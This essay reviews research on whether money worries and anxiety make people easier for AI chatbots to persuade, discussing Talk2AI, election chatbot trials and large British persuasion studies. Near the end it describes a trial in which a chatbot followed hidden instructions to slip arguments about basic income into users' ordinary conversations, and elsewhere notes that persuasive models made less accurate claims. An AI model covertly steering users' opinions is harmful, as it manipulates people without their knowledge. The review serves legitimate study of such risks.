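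The other study, *Cash and Cognition* (Eizmendi and Reyes, 2025), found a much smaller effect. It used the randomly varying payment dates of a large welfare programme to compare 185,000 students taking a college admission exam. Students whose families received their payment in the days before the exam scored 0.01 SD higher than those whose families received it the week after. The gains came mainly on the last questions and the easier ones, where a tired or distracted student might lose marks.

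Money worries can therefore sometimes weaken sustained attention, but they do not routinely lower people's IQ scores by 13 points. Kaur and colleagues suggest that results vary because studies differ in how poor their participants are, how much relief the money brings and what the researchers measure. Results may also vary because making plates for two weeks demands more sustained attention than a short test.

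None of these studies tested persuasion. On the two-step account of persuasion, distraction could make a person easier or harder to persuade, but it should reduce discernment, because a distracted person is less likely to notice the strengths of a good argument or the flaws of a bad one. For example, a person who would normally move 8 points for a sound argument and 4 for a false one might move 6 for each when distracted. The average would still be 6 points, but discernment, the difference between the two, would fall from 4 points to zero. Nobody has shown that money worries do this, and the small effects in most of the field studies suggest that any such loss would usually be much smaller.

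### New interests after a job loss

Economic trouble also changes what people want from politics. For his 2013 paper *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, the political scientist Yotam Margalit surveyed the same Americans repeatedly over four years, before and after the 2008 financial crisis, so he could compare the views of people who lost their jobs with the views they had held earlier. They became considerably more supportive of welfare spending, and Republicans changed more than Democrats. The change mostly faded once their employment improved.

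This does not show that unemployed people are easier to persuade. People who lose their jobs need unemployment benefits more than before and may support them for that reason, even if no one has tried to persuade them. Their opinion has then changed, but their susceptibility to persuasion may not have. A panel study cannot measure that susceptibility without a persuasive message.

New interests can also make a person respond more strongly to some messages. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains that a bill would extend unemployment benefits by six months. An employed listener might move 2 points towards supporting the bill, and an unemployed listener might move 8. The unemployed listener is more susceptible to this message, but her reasoning may be sound, because the bill is worth more to her. To test whether job loss has weakened her judgement, researchers could include false claims about the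 bill and check whether she rejects them as often as the employed listener does. They could also use a topic in which neither listener has a personal stake, such as the rules for naming streets.

### Telling people that AI threatens jobs

Because researchers can't randomly take away people's jobs, several recent experiments have instead told randomly chosen participants that AI puts their jobs at risk. As in Brader's advertisements, however, the warning is itself the persuasive message. None of these experiments followed it with an argument on another topic, so they mostly measure how people respond to news about AI and jobs.

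Many of the warnings caused little fear. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a basic income. In Britain, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of their 1,041 participants try generative AI. Using it increased support for progressive social policy without making people feel more at risk, so perceived threat is unlikely to explain the change.

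More personal warnings have had mixed results. In *AI Dislocation and Economic Ideology*, Dollman (2025) gave 178 Americans a four-question quiz, then randomly told them that AI would move people like them either up or down the income distribution. The two groups' economic views did not detectably differ afterwards, but the sample was small and included retired people, and some participants guessed that the results were fake. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave US workers estimates of the risk of job loss in their own occupations, which changed how much taxation and government handouts they preferred. This change could be a sensible response to new information about their own future.

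Warnings about AI can also affect attitudes to politics. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), about 1,200 people in Britain and another 1,200 in the United States read that AI either replaces or creates jobs. Those who read that it replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's development. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that, among about 1,500 people in Britain, those who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were more likely to call the political and economic system "rigged". This second result is only a correlation, and a generally pessimistic person might hold both views.

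### Who responded to the warnings

The largest of these experiments comes closest to measuring whether economic position affects how people respond to a message. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, the optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, and the balanced one combined the two. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read nothing.

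| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, so fear of losing work can't be the whole explanation. The statements did not make people think that their own jobs were at greater risk. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

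In the full sample, the statements made people who signed a petition more likely to choose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues also compared several subgroups, and found that the statements shifted choices more towards the optimistic and pessimistic petitions among people who were not in work, education or training, and among people in jobs highly exposed to AI.

This is still weak evidence that economic strain makes people more susceptible. People who are out of work may not be short of money, since they may have savings or a well-paid partner. A more polarised choice of petitions also doesn't show that people moved further towards the statement they had read. And the researchers compared many characteristics, including age, ideology and attitudes to technology, so some differences could have appeared by chance.

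Existing beliefs may explain part of the difference too. The statements mostly affected the policy views of people whose earlier opinions conflicted with them. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) likewise found, in the United States and Germany, that the same scientific information about automation changed people's policy demands in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs. If unemployed people start with different beliefs about AI, they could respond differently to a message about it even if unemployment doesn't affect how they reason.

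The survey's procedure may also have hidden differences in attention. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and could reread it as often as they liked. Poorer and less educated people, and those outside the labour force, were more likely to give up at this point. The experiment therefore lost some of the people money worries might have distracted most, and made the rest take in the message. When Battiston and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts' age, education, income and employment, the average effects became slightly stronger. But that adjustment assumes people who gave up would have responded like similar people who stayed, which is doubtful if they gave up because they could not concentrate.

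## A four-week Italian study that recorded unpaid bills and neuroticism

Talk2AI is one of the few studies to record both money trouble and a form of anxiety among people who then argued with an AI system. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who trusted language models more also said the conversations had changed their opinions more. But it does not report whether people who struggled to pay their bills, or who scored high on neuroticism, differed from everyone else.

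### What participants did

A companion paper by Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), *Talk2AI*, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited people aged 18 to 69 through a survey panel and randomly assigned each to one of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large). Participants knew they were talking to an AI and kept the same model and topic for all four weeks.

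Each conversation had ten turns. Participants opened with a message of at least 50 words, and on-screen cards encouraged them to ask for details, argue back or question the assistant's certainty. The software also gave the model instructions that participants could not see, first to point out any fallacies in the participant's arguments, and then to keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject.

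These instructions did not give the model a side to argue for. It could have criticised the reasoning of someone who wanted faster action on climate change as well as someone who thought the danger exaggerated. The chatbot in the basic income trial, by contrast, argued for a set position. The study therefore can't show how far a model could change these people's views if it were instructed to persuade them.

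### Measures of strain, anxiety and influence

Four of the characteristics that the researchers recorded matter here.

| Characteristic | What participants were asked | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | Whether they had difficulty paying bills in the past 12 months | Yes or no |
| Subjective social status | Their place on an imaginary ladder, with the people who have the most money, education and job opportunities at the top | 1 to 100 |
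| Employment status | Their current job | Self-employed, employed, on a contract between the two, not employed, or other |
| Neuroticism | Whether they are relaxed and handle stress well, and whether they get agitated easily | Agreement from 1 to 5 with each statement |

The question about bills is a good measure of economic strain, although it groups people who struggled with one bill with people who struggled all year. The employment question doesn't separate people looking for work from others without a job, such as students and retired people. No question covered fear of losing a job, so the study did not measure economic threat.

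The two statements about stress and agitation come from a ten-item personality questionnaire that covers five traits. They give a rough measure of trait anxiety, and rough measures usually make a real link look weaker than it is. The study did not measure state anxiety.

After each conversation, participants used sliders to answer four questions:

- How convinced were they of their initial arguments?
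- How much had the conversation changed their opinion on the topic?
- How much did it feel like talking with a human?
- If they had €100, how much would they keep rather than donate to an organisation working on the topic?

The second question is the main measure of persuasion, but it relies on participants' own estimates of how much their opinions had changed. It also did not record the direction of the change, so a person whose original view had hardened could report a large change.

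The answers can be hard to interpret. In a sample record from the dataset paper, one participant rated their conviction in their initial arguments at 100 and the change in their opinion at 50. They may have learned something without giving up any argument, or 50 may have just seemed a safe answer. Their written comment doesn't clarify which, because it is a general account of the causes of climate change, partly in bullet points, and reads more like copied text than a personal view.

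### Two ways of finding who reported more change

Carrillo and colleagues first used a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts conversations into groups using a series of questions, such as whether the participant's trust score is above a certain level, and predicts that a conversation will have the average outcome of its group. The researchers started with 58 pieces of information about the participants and conversations and removed the least useful ones step by step. They then repeatedly trained the forest on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

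The forest model accounted for 34% of the variation in reported opinion change. Its typical error was about 25 points on the slider, compared with about 31 points for guessing the average every time. Each participant supplied four conversations, so these figures would overstate the model's accuracy if the same person's conversations appeared in both the training and test data.

The researchers calculated SHAP values to see which characteristics the forest used most. These values divide the difference between a participant's prediction and the average prediction among the characteristics. If the average prediction is 45 points and the forest predicts 65 for one participant, the SHAP values might attribute 12 of the extra 20 points to high trust, 5 to extraversion and 3 to everything else. This explains the forest's prediction but doesn't show why the person changed their mind. If two characteristics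 usually occur together, such as unpaid bills and low social status, the forest may use one and hardly use the other, so a characteristic can rank low and still matter.

The second analysis was a mixed-effects model, a type of regression for repeated measurements of the same people. In simplified form, it is:

reported change = average + measured characteristics + personal offset + leftover variation

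The regression included difficulty paying bills, social status, employment and the five personality traits. Each characteristic's coefficient is the difference in reported change associated with it when all the other measured characteristics are equal. The personality coefficients could change from week to week, so the regression could have shown, for example, whether neuroticism mattered more as the conversations went on. The personal offset is the amount by which someone reports more or less change than expected across all four weeks.

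The measured characteristics explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and adding the personal offsets raised this to 55%. People therefore differed consistently in how much change they reported, largely for reasons the study had not measured. Some may be easier to persuade, while others may just tend to push sliders towards the high end.

### Trust in language models

Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change in the random forest, and the regression also linked the two. The trust questionnaire included questions about whether people felt at ease sharing ideas with language models and whether they trusted them more than other people. Carrillo and colleagues also say that people higher in agreeableness, extraversion and need for cognition (the enjoyment of difficult thinking) tended to report more change.

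Trust may well make people easier to persuade, but the link could arise in other ways. Agreeing with any trust question raised a participant's trust score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on trust and might also report more opinion change. Participants also answered the trust questions before every conversation, so from the second week on, someone might have reported more trust because an earlier conversation had impressed them.

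An experiment can test the causal claim by giving people reasons to trust or distrust an AI system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser and randomly varied how often it argued for the correct answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on consistently accurate advisers 67% of the time and on consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, a good record gave the adviser no advantage, and consistently wrong advisers still persuaded people 48% of the time. Experience can affect how much people rely on an AI system, but only if they can tell whether it was right. However, the experiment varied the adviser's record, not the participants' general trust in AI.

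Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best, whereas in Talk2AI such people reported more opinion change. But Jones and colleagues recorded whether people changed their answers to factual questions, while Talk2AI participants reported how much they thought their opinions had changed. People who enjoy thinking may be more willing to say that an argument affected them, even if they rarely abandon their position. If so, the Talk2AI results partly reflect who notices or admits being influenced.

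Trust may also be related to anxiety, although the evidence is mixed. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed the trust questionnaire with 1,000 Americans in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*. For the 397 who had used language models and gave usable descriptions of how they felt when using them, software estimated stress from the words they chose. Those with more signs of stress trusted the models slightly less (correlations of −0.13 and −0.15 with the two parts of the questionnaire), but this may reflect dislike of the technology more than general distress. Among the 479 people who had never used a language model, the more neurotic ones trusted them slightly more (0.11 and 0.15).

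### The missing coefficients

The regression must have produced coefficients for difficulty paying bills, social status and neuroticism, but neither Talk2AI paper reports them. The main paper refers to supplementary tables of significant predictors, but these are missing from the version posted in April 2026. So it is unknown whether people with unpaid bills or high neuroticism reported more opinion change than others, less, or about the same.

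Even a statistically insignificant coefficient would leave room for a sizeable difference. Suppose that a fifth of the participants, 154 people, had trouble paying their bills and the other 616 did not. The published figures imply that, after allowing for the measured characteristics, people's four-week averages varied with a standard deviation of roughly 22 points. The smallest difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is then about:

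2.8 × 22 × √(1/154 + 1/616) ≈ 5.5 points

The study could easily miss a difference of 3 or 4 points on the 100-point slider. It would be even less sensitive if trouble paying bills overlapped heavily with low social status, because their effects would be hard to separate in the regression.

The coefficients would also leave out any differences that arise from trust in language models, because the regression compares people with equal trust. If people with unpaid bills reported 6 points more opinion change than others, and 4 of those points arose because they trust language models more, the coefficient for unpaid bills would be only 2 points. That would be the right figure for the effect of strain apart from trust, but it would understate the total difference between the groups. Researchers could calculate both figures, because Carrillo and colleagues have posted the data publicly on GitHub.

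Neither figure would measure discernment. Automated analysis found logical fallacies in 14.5% of the models' messages and 17% of the participants', but the regression did not test whether fallacious messages affected anxious or financially strained people differently. An anxious person may also respond strongly to a conversation about maths anxiety because it concerns a problem they have, not because they are generally easier to persuade.

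### Does AI persuade "only" susceptible people?

The main paper's title claims much more than its evidence supports. To show that language models persuade *only* psychologically susceptible people, the researchers would have to show that the models do not persuade other people. But the analyses show that reported change tends to be higher among people with certain characteristics. For example, if people with low trust reported an average change of 30 points and people with high trust reported 55, trust would predict reported change even though both groups reported some.

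The study also had no group that went without a persuasive conversation. Participants might have reported some opinion change even after an unrelated chat, or after writing down their thoughts about the topic every week. Randomised trials with control groups can separate these effects from persuasion. In the basic income trial, for example, open conversation shifted even people who had initially opposed the chatbot's position, which casts doubt on any general claim that chatbots persuade only susceptible people.

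Participants' convictions remained fairly stable over the four weeks. People who were highly convinced of their initial arguments rarely became much less so, and changes from one week to the next were usually small. This stability doesn't show that most people resisted the models, because participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation changed their minds and the next three did not, their ratings would look just as stable. Carrillo and colleagues advise treating reported opinion change as a sense of having been influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change in belief. By that standard, the study did not establish whom the models had persuaded.

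The people who finished the study may also be unusual. Of the 2,545 people initially invited, 814 completed all four weeks, and quality checks reduced this number to 770. The final data exclude 1,367 complete conversations by people who did not finish the study or failed a check. If people who disliked the models left early, the results would overstate the models' influence. The study would also have lost many of the people most relevant to this question if the most hard-pressed left because they lacked the time or concentration.

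One of the quality checks could have had a similar effect. It removed people who gave the same answer to all 24 questions about trust, thinking and personality, a reasonable way to find inattentive participants. But under the scarcity hypothesis, money worries distract people, so the check may have removed some of the people those worries affected most. The researchers asked about unpaid bills at registration, before anyone had dropped out, so they could compare those who stayed with those who left. Outsiders can't, because the public files cover only the final 770 participants.

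## What large AI persuasion trials show about who is moved

Larger trials avoid Talk2AI's main weaknesses because they randomly assign people to chatbots that argue for a set position. These trials leave little doubt that AI can change political opinions, and they partly explain how, but they are much less informative about who changes most. Several recorded income or education, but they rarely report whether richer and poorer people responded differently, and they largely leave out anxiety.

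### Chatbots that argued for candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of two leading candidates, and rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Among 2,306 Americans, those who got the pro-Trump chatbot finished 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who got the pro-Harris one. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These gaps compare groups whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates, so the effect of a single chatbot would be smaller.

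Much of the gap came from the chatbots' use of facts. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland.

In the United States, the chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among people who opposed the candidate the chatbot promoted, and made people more likely to vote mostly among those who already supported that candidate. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that opponents moved by 10 points or more in many cases.

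### Looking for persuadable people with a causal forest

After seeing the main results, Lin and colleagues searched the Canadian and Polish data for characteristics that made people easier to persuade. They label this analysis exploratory and post hoc, so later studies need to test its results.

They used a causal forest, which predicts how much a treatment changes an outcome, whereas the random forest in the Talk2AI study predicted the outcome itself. Each tree in a causal forest divides people into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible.

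Suppose that among Canadians under 40, the average preference is 35 after the pro-Carney chatbot and 49 after the pro-Poilievre one. Among older Canadians, the averages are 38 and 44. The gap is 14 points for the younger group and 6 for the older one, so age would be a good way to split people in a tree. The program would then search for further splits within each age group. Like a random forest, it averages the results of many trees.

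A characteristic's importance depends on how often the trees split on it and where in the tree those splits occur. Lin and colleagues then used data from people left out of the forest's training to estimate how the effect varied with one characteristic while the others stayed at their medians.

The Canadian forest used 19 characteristics:

- **Personal background:** age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, type of area and belief in God.
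- **Politics:** candidate preference, likelihood of voting, political orientation, social and economic conservatism, political interest, political involvement, warmth towards each of the two main parties, and the importance of policy issues.
- **AI:** general trust in AI and everyday use of it.

The Polish forest used nearly the same list, without ethnicity. Income is the only item about personal finances on either list. Neither includes unpaid bills, debt, fear of losing a job or any form of anxiety.

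In Canada, trust in AI was the most important characteristic, and people with more trust moved further. This supports the link in Talk2AI with a better measure than self-reported change. In Poland, age was the most important characteristic, and older people moved less. The top characteristic differed between the two countries, which is a reason for caution about both results.

Income did not rank first in either country, but this is weak evidence about economic strain, which people can face at any income. As in Talk2AI, the forest may also have relied on characteristics related to income, here age and education, leaving little for income itself to explain.

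The trial was also small for this purpose. In Canada, 766 people talked to a chatbot that was free to use facts, and the standard error of the 10-point gap (a measure of its uncertainty) was 1.29 points. If we simply compared the poorest fifth with everyone else, the smallest difference that we would have an 80% chance of detecting is about:

2.8 × 1.29 × √(1/0.2 + 1/0.8) ≈ 9 points

The trial could reliably detect a difference in the poorest people only if the chatbots' effect on them was almost double the average effect or close to zero. A trial of the same design with 100 times as many people could detect a difference of about 0.9 points.

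### Why AI persuades

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with British adults. The reported total of 76,977 participants includes people who took part more than once, and the number of individuals was 42,357. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what makes AI persuasive.

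Instructing the AI to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques that psychologists recommended, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or first drawing out the listener's own views, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

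The extra claims were often less accurate. When the researchers asked one version of GPT-4o to use information, fact-checking software rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to use made-up information produced more false claims with no detectable gain in persuasion.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by slowing AI down. Across four studies, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI or human persuaders. AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

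When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Because speed, length and claims all changed together, this experiment alone can't show that the drop in claims made AI less persuasive. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, for both human and AI persuaders.

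Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If most people are this bad at telling true claims from false ones in a fast, fact-heavy conversation, anxiety or money worries can't make them much worse at it. Those worries could still make people more or less easily persuaded by all claims, true or false.

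The effect of money worries may depend on why making many claims persuades people, which the data don't show. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or that people may treat the list's length as a sign of a strong case. Someone distracted by debt would take in fewer claims, so under the first two explanations they should be persuaded less. Under the third, they might be persuaded as much as anyone else, or more, because noticing that a list is long takes little effort.

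When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Opinions and actions

People in economic trouble usually lose money through their actions, so an effect on opinions may be a poor guide to harm. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

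The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while behaviour changed mostly among people who had. Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern for candidate preference and voting.

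A person under economic strain who already wants a loan to cover the rent is like someone who already supports a petition but hasn't signed it. A chatbot might only need to help the borrower fill out the loan application. A trial that measured opinions about borrowing would miss that effect.

The petition studies recorded income and education, but the published checks use them only to adjust the average effect. Testing whether the effect differs by income takes one more term in the regression:

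signing = *a* + *b* × conversation + *c* × income + *d* × (conversation × income)

The coefficient *c* captures whether richer people are more or less likely to sign, regardless of what they talked about. Only *d* shows whether the chatbot influenced richer or poorer people more. Researchers who include *c* but leave out *d* assume that everyone is equally susceptible, whatever their income.

Donations raise the same issue more directly, because giving away the same amount is a bigger sacrifice for a poorer person. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The main analysis adjusted for age, political ideology and existing support for the charity, but not income, so we can't tell from these averages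 whether people who needed the money gave as readily as people who didn't.

### Comparisons between people

In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a planned test of whether 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics affected AI's lead over human persuaders. Two made a clear difference. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it, perhaps partly because the latter had less room to move. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

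These figures measure AI's lead over human persuaders, not people's susceptibility to AI. Suppose AI moves anxious people by 20 points and calm people by 10, while human persuaders move them by 14 and 4. AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, so anxiety would not count as a moderator in this analysis, even though AI moves anxious people twice as far. Finding that any of the other 12 characteristics did not moderate AI's lead would therefore not show that AI persuades everyone equally.

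The levers study could have measured very precisely who is more susceptible to persuasion. It recorded participants' education and political knowledge, but its supplement lists no comparison of persuasive effects by either. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a trial in which chatbots tried to correct misconceptions, recorded income, education and trust in AI before the conversation. Its data could show whether poorer people changed their views more, but its background questions did not cover anxiety.

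Small trials can easily miss such differences. In three of their experiments with AI advisers, Jones and colleagues gave people a questionnaire on their general susceptibility to persuasion. Higher scorers were easier to persuade by a similar amount each time, but the result was statistically clear only in the third experiment and when the researchers combined all three.

Conspiracy theories would be a good subject for testing whether anxious people are more susceptible to AI persuasion. Trials led by the psychologist Thomas Costello, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, have shown that AI can persuade people to reject conspiracy theories (in 2024) and to adopt them (in 2026). A single trial that tried both would measure discernment, since one chatbot would lead people towards the truth and the other away from it.

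Most conspiracy theories also describe a hidden danger. Albertson and Gadarian found that people worried about immigration favoured threatening news, which suggests that anxious people may be easier to talk into a conspiracy theory than out of one. To test this, researchers would have to compare how anxiety affects persuasion towards conspiracy theories with how it affects persuasion away from them.

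### Differences between studies and differences between people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found an explanation for the wide variation in persuasion results other than some people being far more persuadable than others. It combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI and humans were equally persuasive on average (a difference of 0.02 SD), but chance did not account for about three quarters of the variation in results.

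The model used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic together accounted for 82% of the real variation between the studies. None of the three was statistically significant alone, and with only 12 results, a combination can fit well partly by chance. The average is also out of date, because most of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-4 and newer models have since beaten expert humans.

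Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

However, you can't tell from a study's average who moved. The invented numbers below show how many points people moved in two studies, each with equal numbers of anxious and calm people.

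| Group | Study with a single message | Study with a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious people, if anxiety matters | 7 | 15 |
| Calm people, if anxiety matters | 1 | 9 |
| Anxious people, if anxiety makes no difference | 4 | 12 |
| Calm people, if anxiety makes no difference | 4 | 12 |
| Average in either case | 4 | 12 |

The averages are 4 and 12 whether or not anxiety matters, and the format explains the whole difference between the studies. A meta-analysis that uses only averages would therefore produce the same result in both cases. It could detect an effect of anxiety if some studies had recruited many more anxious people than others, but most of these studies recruited from the same few online panels. To find out whether anxiety matters, researchers would need to combine the participants' individual records, or at least each study's separate estimates for anxious and calm people.

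### Does personalisation help?

So far, tailoring political arguments to individuals has added little to AI's persuasiveness. Many people fear that AI will learn each person's weak points and tailor its arguments to them. If tailoring were very powerful, a chatbot that knew about someone's debts or anxiety could be especially dangerous.

The levers study tested three methods of personalisation. The researchers told some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on past conversations that included personal information. They also used a separate program to choose the reply most likely to persuade each participant, out of a dozen or more options. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%, and no method added more than 1 point.

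Two other studies also found no clear benefit from personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from May 2024 in which GPT-4 wrote messages about immigration for 1,862 Americans and about teachers' political views for another 1,819. Messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. In Lin and colleagues' trial in Poland, removing personalisation reduced the gap between the two chatbots by 1.6 points, but the uncertainty ranged from a reduction of 6.0 points to an increase of 2.9.

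These results make it less likely that a chatbot could greatly increase its influence just by using someone's age and party. They are weaker evidence about distress, because even the fullest profiles that Hackenburg and colleagues used did not cover financial strain or anxiety. Those profiles contained each person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they considered the issue.

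The average gain can also be small when a minority gains much more. If tailoring added 2 points for the most distressed fifth of people and 0.04 points for everyone else, the average gain would still be 0.43 points (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.04). Nobody has shown that this happens, but the published average is consistent with it.

The comparison also understates how much a chatbot can adapt. A model without a profile can still respond to what the user writes, such as a mention of an eviction notice, so the experiments measured only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation.

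Tailoring an argument is only one way to target distressed people. A lender or a political campaign could use one standard message and send it mainly to people who have just lost a job, or send it on the day a bill is due. The personalisation experiments did not test this kind of targeting, because the researchers assigned participants to conversations at random. Choosing whom to contact and when may be more effective than tailoring the message.

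## How often AI persuasion reaches people, and which people

The large persuasion trials ensured that every participant heard the chatbot's case. In ordinary life, people mostly use chatbots to look things up or get work done, and a persuasive message reaches them only if the subject comes up. Simon (2026), who studies AI's social effects at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. The article cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is fairly modest because both figures include the cost of reaching people.

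The best evidence on exposure comes from the basic income trial, whose covert arm tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, offering to pay them for using a new general-purpose chatbot. After about four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

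- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income.
- **One open conversation (632 people):** the chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks, and the final survey then included a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot behaved normally, and the final survey included a placebo conversation.

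In the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally.

Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069), or about 1 percentage point in support for the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. Both models had been persuasive in an earlier test with 1,000 people, where one open conversation moved opinions by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other.

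### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot had few chances to raise basic income, although the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on everyday life. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%. Other political subjects were even rarer, with the war in Iran coming up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Partway through the study, the researchers added news stories and suggested questions that gave the chatbot more chances, but it still raised basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject.

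About half of the group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that share gives a rough estimate of the effect on the people it reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This assumes that the hidden instructions affected people only through those conversations. If so, the people reached still moved about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation, so rarity explains only part of the gap.

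| Comparison | Effect (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion, everyone | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Covert persuasion, estimate for people it reached | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Covert persuasion, people with an opening in the week before the final survey | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| Covert persuasion, people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| One open conversation | 0.358 | 0.027 |

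The effect was larger among people with a recent opening, which suggests that some of the influence faded within days. But people created these openings themselves, so those with a recent one may differ in other ways. The messages were also much shorter in covert conversations, where the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in open ones.

People predicted to create more openings for persuasion had more persuasive conversations, but their views did not shift detectably more. Velez and colleagues made these predictions by replaying each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instructions. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third.

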